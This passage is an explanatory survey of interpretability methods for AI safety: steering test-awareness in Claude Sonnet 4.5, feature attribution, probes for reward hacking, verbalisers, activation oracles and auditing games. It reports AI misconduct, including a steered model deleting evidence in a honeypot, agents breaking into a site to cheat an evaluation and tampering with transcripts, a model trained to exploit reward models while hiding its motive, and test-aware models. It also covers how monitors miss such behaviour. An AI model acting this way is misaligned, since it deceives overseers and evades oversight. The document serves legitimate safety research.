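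| Test set | Responses mentioning a test, before steering | Misaligned actions, before steering | Misaligned actions, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The 8–9% comes from the most effective directions. Most of the others produced between 1% and 5%, or had no effect. On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, so some of them did this without changing its behavior.

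In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been passing trade secrets to students. A compliance scan is coming, and the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Without steering, the model refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the test-related directions, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that a model can recognize a test and act on that without mentioning it. But the steered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an act, so the steering may just have made it think less carefully.

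Pushing a model hard enough in any direction might make it behave worse. To check this, the researchers also steered with ten random features, at the same strength as the ten learned features they had chosen. The random features reduced the model's remarks about tests by less than the chosen ones did, and caused no misaligned actions. This is a useful control for the chosen features but a looser one for the four simple directions, whose strengths varied. According to Nanda and colleagues, the best direction was one of those four.

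The researchers also could not rule out that their directions mixed recognition of tests with something like ethical restraint, in which case suppressing them would cause bad behaviour simply by weakening that restraint. They thought this unlikely because the sentences they used don't refer to good or bad conduct. Without steering, the features predicted behaviour only weakly. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, the four original features separated good behaviour from bad a little better than chance among responses that didn't mention a test.

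So recognizing tests accounts for some, but not all, of the perfect score. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 stayed below the 11% rate of its predecessor, Sonnet 4, on the honeypots. The earlier snapshot reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, so later training had probably improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognizing tests. Nobody worked out the mechanism. Anthropic notes that it need not involve strategic deception, since noticing a test might remind the model of its principles.

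This was enough for a practical decision, because it showed that the tests needed to be more realistic. That problem has since grown. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Tracing bad answers to a few features

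Anthropic's researchers had a good idea of what to suppress, but researchers often don't. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI searches about 2 million features for the ones behind a bad answer.

OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after problematic training. Researchers picked the features whose activity differed most between the two versions, then steered the model with each one to see whether it affected the behaviour. But training changes many things at once, and the biggest changes may not be the ones that cause the bad answers. The method also requires two closely related models.

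The newer method, from December 2025, finds its candidates in the misbehaving model alone. The researchers collect prompts to which it sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and look for features that made the bad response more likely than the good one. The direct way to do this would be to set one feature to its average level, measure how much less likely the bad response becomes, and repeat that for all 2 million. To avoid this, they estimate the effects with a standard approximation. For a feature with direction *d*, at one token of the prompt, the estimate is:

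δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here *a* is the model's activity at that token and *ā* is its average over many prompts. The gradient, *g*, gives the effect of a small change in activity on the loss, which rises as the response becomes less likely. A negative g · d therefore means increasing the feature makes the response more likely. The last bracket measures how far the feature is above its usual level. A feature gets a high score only if it promotes the response and is unusually active on the prompt.

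Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is 3 units above average and each unit lowers the loss on the bad response by 0.2, so its score for that response is 0.6. The good response follows the same prompt, so the feature is again 3 units above average. If each unit lowers the loss on the good response by only 0.05, its score is 0.15. The difference of 0.45 estimates how much more the feature lowered the loss on the bad response than on the good one. The researchers average these differences over tokens and prompts and keep the top 100 features, or about one in 20,000.

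The approximation assumes that every unit of a feature's activation has the same effect, which can be badly wrong. So the researchers check each of the 100 features by steering. They suppress the feature in the misbehaving model or strengthen it in a well-behaved one, then have GPT-5 grade the new responses.

The researchers tried this on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. They used 35 pairs of good and bad responses for this model, and 148 pairs for the second, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the top 100 features could steer the behaviour, and the average effect was larger, than when the researchers chose features by the difference in activity between two models.

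The same feature ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% in one test and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. GPT-5 described the feature as long political argument when given the text that activated it most, but as provocative and aggressive when given the responses it produced under steering. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature. A reader who had looked only at the text examples would probably have labeled it political and not investigated further.

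As with the Texas swap, strengthening a feature shows that it can produce a behaviour, but suppressing it in the misbehaving model gives more evidence about what caused the original answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing reached a tested presence claim while leaving nearly all of the 2 million features unread.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Nanda and colleagues call their version of this approach pragmatic interpretability. They say each project should have a "North Star", a stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) going well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Future models aren't available for study, so the project also needs a proxy task that researchers can measure on a current model, such as suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it is being tested. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researchers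 that they had moved towards the North Star.

The team's main evidence is its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, the networks that learn features from a model's activity. It spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress by how closely a small number of active features could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for understanding a model. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The features were still good at revealing things nobody had expected, but when researchers already knew what they were looking for, collecting a suitable set of examples usually worked better.

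The post also argues that the field's useful results so far have come from partial understanding. In the team's view, networks have some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail or bound its influence, but defenders of full understanding worry about it.

The team considers reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want all exhaustive work to stop, but it thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical problems. This is partly because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to favour work that would help in that period. Someone who expects AGI to take much longer could accept most of the argument and still choose differently.

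### Why Anthropic's team moved the same way

A year later, Lindsey gave more immediate reasons for the change at Anthropic. Claude and other AI systems had been involved in incidents that included cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way. These are narrow questions about past events, and investigators can't wait for a complete account of the model before answering them.

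Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the most convenient step in the DeepMind team's method, since the team formed its hypothesis in the shutdown investigation by reading what Gemini wrote. If models write down less of their thinking, researchers will have to look inside them more often, even for simple questions.

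Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Progress has been faster on tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, though not as its main safeguard. The team still does some basic science.

### When the task drifts from the goal

A researcher can keep improving on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the DeepMind post, identifies this risk throughout the framework, and Nanda and colleagues raise it themselves. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to admissions like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie.

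They also point out that the Sonnet 4.5 researchers would have been wrong to choose directions by how much misbehaviour each one caused. That would have been a search for misbehaviour, but the researchers wanted to learn whether recognizing tests had been preventing it. Anthropic's experiment has a mild form of this problem, because the researchers set the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without spoiling the model's output.

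A proxy can also go out of date, so a method that wins every comparison now could fail on the future models that matter most. One commenter on the DeepMind post expected prefilling to work less well on future models, because smarter models may check for it and today's don't.

The team recommends that researchers keep testing the proxy by asking how it could diverge from the goal, trying it on different data, and replacing it when it stops tracking the goal. This is sensible, but it only catches the gaps that someone thinks of. The objection is strongest against claims that a method will work on future models. It is weaker when researchers can directly test the model in question, as with Gemini and the shutdown script.

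Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the approach leaves no room for understanding. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with methods that skip that work. The research that survives is whatever scores best on the metric, whether or not it explains anything. A fair answer, given in the DeepMind post, is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. One such task is to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from behaving deceptively, which is hard to do reliably without knowing something about why the model was deceptive.

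### Finding only what someone asked about

An investigation that starts from a question may miss whatever the question leaves out. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) uses the story of Galileo to argue for open-ended science. Venetian glassmakers were making spectacles, and the city's senators valued telescopes for spotting distant ships. Galileo pointed one at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been struggling with the great scientific questions of the time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and added that context to the essay. In the corrected story, Galileo had a question in mind but no application, and pragmatic interpretability allows for research of that kind.

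The DeepMind team allows exploration if it has a time limit and ends in a test. In one project it supervised, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent answers or claim not to know things it did know. The Sonnet 4.5 work also began loosely, with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help before then.

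DeepMind's researchers disagree about how much of this open-ended work the field needs. They accept that it may lead to the biggest discoveries, and argue only that the field already has plenty of it because many researchers enjoy it most.

Exploration answers part of the objection. Comparing two snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 could have revealed almost anything that training had changed, and it did find changes unrelated to tests, such as more activity in features for factual explanation on a test of flattery. But such a comparison tends to miss mechanisms that were equally active in both snapshots. OpenAI's method has a different limitation, because it can't start until someone has examples of the bad behaviour. Both methods can lead to surprising claims that a mechanism is present, but neither gives any assurance that a mechanism it didn't find is absent.

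### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a more serious form of the same problem. In a small demonstration, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Parts of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this with better than trivial accuracy. The correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. The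 probe is a harder case because even a random network passes along information about the words in its input, and a probe can pick up that information even if the network doesn't use it.

In other studies cited in the paper, most of the field's main tools, including learned features and circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations for random networks. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a version of the system in which the supposed mechanism can't exist. Researchers can randomize all the weights or one block of them, shuffle the labels, or rotate the activity at the layer under study. Several of these checks take no more compute than a single run of the model. With 20 random versions, a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

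The paper shares the pragmatists' view that explanations should be useful, but points out that a practical benchmark without such a comparison can also produce dead salmons. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

Both worked examples hold up fairly well here. Their main results are changes in what a model does, which are harder to get by accident than a convincing label. Both also include a comparison between the chosen directions and random ones. For a question about steering, this check is more relevant than a comparison with a random network, which has no good behaviour for steering to disrupt. However, Anthropic used only ten random features, so the lowest p-value the paper's formula can give is 1/11, or about 0.09, even before correcting for the choice of the best of 14 directions. Testing ten or twenty more random directions would have been an easy improvement.

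More controls would not solve what the paper describes as the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. This happens easily in networks with redundant pathways, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The Sonnet 4.5 result has the same problem, because the steering could have changed the model's behaviour either by stopping it from recognizing the test or by weakening its ethical restraint. To separate these explanations, researchers would need an experiment for which they predict different results, such as applying the same steering in situations that the model already takes to be real. If the model still behaved worse there, loss of restraint would be the better explanation.

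## Getting an answer without reading a circuit

The investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered its question by steering with 14 directions, without drawing a circuit. Several tools make this kind of shortcut routine. They take an activation, the model's internal activity at one token position and layer, and return a score, a few sentences or a list of words. Because the reader no longer traces how one feature influenced another, they depend much more on the tool being right.

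### Probes for reward hacking

A probe answers one fixed question. Researchers train it on activations from labelled examples, such as honest code and code that cheats a test. *hacktrace* (2026) dates the idea to 2016.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, a growing problem in which models get a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by stealing the answer key. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Models involved in the incident also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so a monitor that reads only what models write could miss this kind of cheating.

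The Goodfire team ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Their definition is broad. It includes copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently, so these figures don't mean that most runs involved anything like a break-in.

To find an internal sign of hacking, the team wrote two kinds of simple code examples and subtracted the average activation for one kind from the average for the other, which gave a direction in the model's activity. The direction might have reflected some quirk of the code, so the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program for turning aerial photographs into maps that cheated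 by hiding information in the image. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general. Probes for this signal caught hacks that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data.

The evidence supports the claim that reward hacking comes with activity that also appears when the model reads about cheating. This is slightly weaker than Goodfire's description of models as "knowing" that they are reward hacking. A task that offers an obvious way to cheat could activate the model's concept of cheating, whether or not the model cheats.

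A probe also needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent examples in a validation set. At that rate, a million honest runs would produce 50,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable for a first filter, because people can't read everything at this scale, and using a second language model to judge it all is slow and expensive. One Anthropic investigation, for example, covered 481 million transcripts.

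What a probe learns depends on its labels. The *hacktrace* dataset labels an attempt to cheat separately from whether the attempt worked, so that researchers can compare what monitors learn from each. Collecting labels takes work, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons could detect harmful text without them. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is hard to outperform when a researcher knows the question in advance and has good examples.

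### Turning an activation into text and back

Often the researcher doesn't know the question. A natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, describes an activation without being told what to look for. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which learn together:

1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study and save the activation at one token, typically from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
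2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of that model, receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. It also rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match.

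The researchers score the result by the share of variation that survives the trip through text:

score = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, *h̄* is the average activation, and E means averaging over many examples. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is missing from the text and remains unread, like the error nodes in an attribution graph.

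A description can score well without being true or even readable. A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages cut off at a random point and wrote down what a language model must be "thinking about" there. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 and taught the verbaliser to write coherent text. In early runs without it, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. The drawback is that the verbaliser starts from another model's guesses about what goes on inside a model, and the researchers did not carefully study what biases this introduces.

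The two models could also have developed a private code, for instance by hiding information in word order. The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly each time. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The best case for the method comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training data had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such data. A probe would have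 been little help at the start, because nobody had a reason to train one for "the user is secretly Russian".

### Oracles and word lists

An activation oracle takes a question along with a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholders into a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and added the saved activations to the oracle's own activity at those positions. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, which included questions about instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end chip. The oracles could report information that a model had learned in further training and that appeared nowhere in the prompt. On four auditing tasks, they did at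 least as well as earlier tools that use a model's internals.

Asking a question is convenient, but the oracle can guess an answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but invented explanation about memorable brand names. The narrow training data probably made this worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. It had to present the two options in both orders and average the results, since an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

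Another problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. Its answer could then be correct but reveal nothing about what the model under study had worked out. Oracles can also have blind spots for specific concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports. It compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from the original model or from a version trained to keep a word secret.

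The Jacobian lens gives the reader a ranked list of words without using a second language model, which could make things up. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, at that token and all later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts. Applying the average to a new activation shows which words that activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

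The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting activations into clusters, computing a separate average for each, and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readouts. The improved lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cautions that it is only a hope that the space of these word directions approximates the model's real working space.

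### How often the descriptions are wrong

Verbalisers make things up, but a reader can easily catch some of this by comparing a description with the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions and judge whether each was true. On a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. In general, claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least related to the subject.

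False claims were common and did not become rarer during training, even though the reconstruction score improved, so a better score doesn't mean a more truthful description. Deleting a true claim generally damaged the reconstructor's rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Repetition was more useful in practice, because a claim that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and distrust details that appear only once.

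All these measurements concern claims about the input text. Safety researchers mostly care about claims that can't be checked against any text, such as that the model suspects a trap. The rules of thumb may hold for those claims too, but nobody has measured this.

### Did Claude Opus 4.6 know it was in a test?

The verbaliser's most important use so far was in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to have it replaced and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

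Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured how common this was across 16 evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. A transcript counted if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The grader's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they checked by hand.

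For comparison, the same procedure flagged two of 50 internal transcripts of people using Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, the procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance. On six evaluations, they also steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the share moved in the expected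 direction every time.

If researchers add a "this is a test" direction to the activity and the verbaliser then mentions a test, this shows that the verbaliser can read that direction. That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence about what the model believes without steering. The realistic prompts are better evidence, but the verbaliser started as a copy of Opus 4.6, and on some benchmarks its descriptions gave the benchmark's name. It may have recognized the format itself from traces in the activation, even if the original model had not. The researchers think a single activation leaves little room for such inferences, but they call this speculation.

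The method also missed clear cases of awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, the model openly wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. The method sampled only fifty tokens from responses that run to thousands, so it often skipped the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written remark showed no sign of awareness. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

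### What an answer without a circuit leaves out

A description gives the content of an activation at one point. On its own, it doesn't show whether the model used that content, how that content combined with other content, or what would have happened without it. An attribution graph at least gives researchers a possible path from cause to effect that they can test.

Researchers can recover some of this by turning a description into an intervention. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the end of that line the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. When they added it strongly enough, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about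 half the time, so the planned word had some influence on the line. However, when they replaced the whole activation with the rebuilt one, Opus 4.6's behaviour did not change.

A second experiment came closer to a safety question. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, then steered the model with the resulting difference at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the described content mattered in that setting, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently did not occur through Anthropic's public interface.

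A fact may also affect behaviour through several routes, only one of which a tool can read. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the Jacobian lens, describes an experiment in which researchers altered Claude's readable representation of Spanish. The edit changed Claude's answer on one prompt to "Victor Hugo", but Claude still continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the edit had removed the model's information about the language.

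### Fluent mistakes and production monitors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept the main complaint about verbalisers, which is that a fluent description can be wrong without anyone noticing. A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can infer things the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. A probe is a simple calculation, so it is much less able to add such things.

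The researchers treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them with independent methods. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem and outweighed the tool's answer. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

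The answer is convincing for the cases they checked. But checking it meant reading the circuit, which the description was supposed to make unnecessary. It was also far easier to confirm the arithmetic from the graph than to determine whether the model meant to deceive. Without the check, a reader has a plausible description but doesn't know how likely it is to be false.

Monitors that run all the time can't examine every alarm this closely. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, so it has to sample and may miss the important moment. Probes take little enough compute to run on far more text, but only for questions that someone has already asked. Using either kind of monitor as a training signal creates what *hacktrace* describes as a feedback loop, because the training changes the behaviour that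 the monitor has to detect.

Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn their internal activity into text, though not as its main safeguard. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internals. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring techniques in general, many of which are new and poorly understood. The Opus 4.6 results support that caution, since the verbaliser could miss a suspicion the model had just written down. An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

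## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A model with a hidden objective can behave well in most conversations and deny having the objective when asked, so a reviewer may have no alarming transcript to start from. Researchers therefore practise with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden objective or behaviour in a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

### A model trained to please its graders

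The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges, and the language model can learn to exploit their flaws instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose goal was to exploit these flaws.

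Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, describe two stages of training. In the first, the training text included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, which claimed that all reward models share 52 strange preferences. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that advise people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

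During the second stage, the model also began to act more often on the five preferences that its training never rewarded. It had therefore learned more than separate habits, and seemed to be doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. To win the game, an auditor has to find that motive rather than just list the strange habits.

Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Their success depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the fake documents. Learned features helped, but partly as a way to search that data. The features were learned from text that included the fake documents, so a reader who opened the right feature could use it to find them. In a later experiment, AI agents succeeded with features learned from the model's own training data but failed with features learned from text without the fake documents.

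Two other techniques needed no access to the model's internals. The concealment training covered what the model says as an assistant, so auditors had it write other kinds of text. It revealed information about the preferences in 1.2% of samples when writing the user's next message, and in 11.4% when continuing a passage that describes "the assistant" in the third person.

These leaks depended on the details of the training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning. Both techniques then revealed almost nothing. The researchers also looked at the 20 learned features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active whenever the model acted on a preference, whether adding needless decimal places, recommending a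 film or urging the user to vote.

In the original Llama, though, that feature had responded mostly to chemistry and technology. Someone who didn't already know about the planted objective might label it "chemistry" and move on without seeing why it matters. The replication did not include an auditing game, and the researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

### What the circuits showed

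Anthropic's interpretability researchers also drew attribution graphs for the original Haiku model. They built a replacement model with 10 million features, using text that included the fake documents but no chats. One feature represented the reward-model preferences described in the Oxford paper. In ordinary text, it activated almost exclusively on passages about the paper or those preferences.

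The researchers then took 100 short questions and statements and formatted each as a chat between a person and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100. Without the chat format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which is related to one of the preferences. Five other related features were also active far more often in chats, though one was active in only 19% of the chats.

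The model had apparently tied the objective to the assistant role itself. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the features to appear only where a preference was relevant. The finding also suggests that an auditor could narrow a search by first reading the features that are active in nearly every chat but rarely elsewhere.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed them in three situations. One preference that training had not rewarded was for poems that end with an extra "meta" verse about the poem. In the graph, the bias features and some poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

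In the second situation, the user asked about top law schools. In 42% of 50 samples, the model listed the schools and then told the user to call 911 if they saw a crime, and in 56% it encouraged them to vote after the list. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

In the third, the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate", a habit that training had directly rewarded. The graph showed the bias features promoting "chocolate", but only weakly. Several stronger pathways bypassed them and led directly to "chocolate" from features that are active in cooking contexts generally, such as one for herbs and aromatics. The model had probably learned a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the answer depended on their contribution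 even though it was weak.

If a reviewer asks whether the hidden objective influences the model's cooking advice, the correct answer is yes, and the intervention supports it. But a reviewer who stops there has not examined most of what causes the model to say "chocolate." A developer who tried to fix the model by removing the bias features might find that it still recommends chocolate in some recipes, because the direct habit would remain. If the habit were instead to discourage people from seeing a doctor, leaving it in place could be dangerous.

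The analysts also knew the objective before they began, so they knew which concept to look for among 10 million features and which odd behaviours to trace. Their study is good evidence that circuits can confirm and refine a suspicion about a hidden objective, but it gives little evidence about whether someone without that knowledge would have found the objective.

### Confirming, searching and clearing

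People use "audit" for three tasks that require very different amounts of reading. To confirm a suspicion, a reviewer looks for a mechanism that matches the suspected objective and then intervenes on it, as in the circuit study. To search without a suspicion, the reviewer first has to think of the right hypothesis. To declare a model clean, the reviewer has to claim that no part of the model contains a hidden objective.

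The human teams in the 2025 game were searching for a hidden objective. Most evidence since then also comes from searches, in models where somebody has planted something to find. This makes the task easier than a real audit, where there may be nothing to find. It also means a high score doesn't show that the auditor could recognize a clean model.

### Searching the same model without its training data

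Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the objective in the Haiku model's internals without seeing the incriminating documents. They used AI agents as auditors and built them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original game. The agents could talk to the model and, depending on the set-up, use learned features, search the training data or use a verbaliser, which describes the model's internal activity in words.

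The researchers trained the verbaliser only on general text, but it began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained whatever that model had learned from the fake documents. An agent won if its report showed that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using rules that two of the researchers had checked against 22 reports they graded by hand.

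In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to training data won between 12% and 15% of the time when they had a verbaliser, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the verbaliser's descriptions along the model's response, and found one that identified this as a known reward-model bias. Features learned from general text revealed individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

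A success rate of 12% is low for a single audit, but agents can repeat audits. If runs were independent, 20 of them would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct report. The reviewer would then need to work out which of the 20 reports to believe, when most of them would be wrong. That is much easier than searching from nothing, because each report gives the reviewer a suspicion to test.

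A more serious problem with treating this as a blind search is that the researchers used the circuit study to choose which layer to train the verbaliser on. They chose one just before the model's midpoint, where the study had found a reward-model-bias feature. The output of verbalisers trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but did not mention reward models. A real auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several verbalisers. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main phase of training one took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

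When agents could search the training data, they often did better with less of it. Given only the text from the first stage, they searched for terms like "reward model" and found the fake Oxford paper almost immediately, and the verbaliser added nothing. Given the data from both stages, they won less often, apparently because they assumed the problem had started in the second stage and searched mainly there. The verbaliser helped in that case.

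When a document reveals the objective, searching for that document can work better than reading the model's internals. Anthropic develops verbalisers anyway because real misalignment may come from very rare data, or from no particular data at all.

### AuditBench

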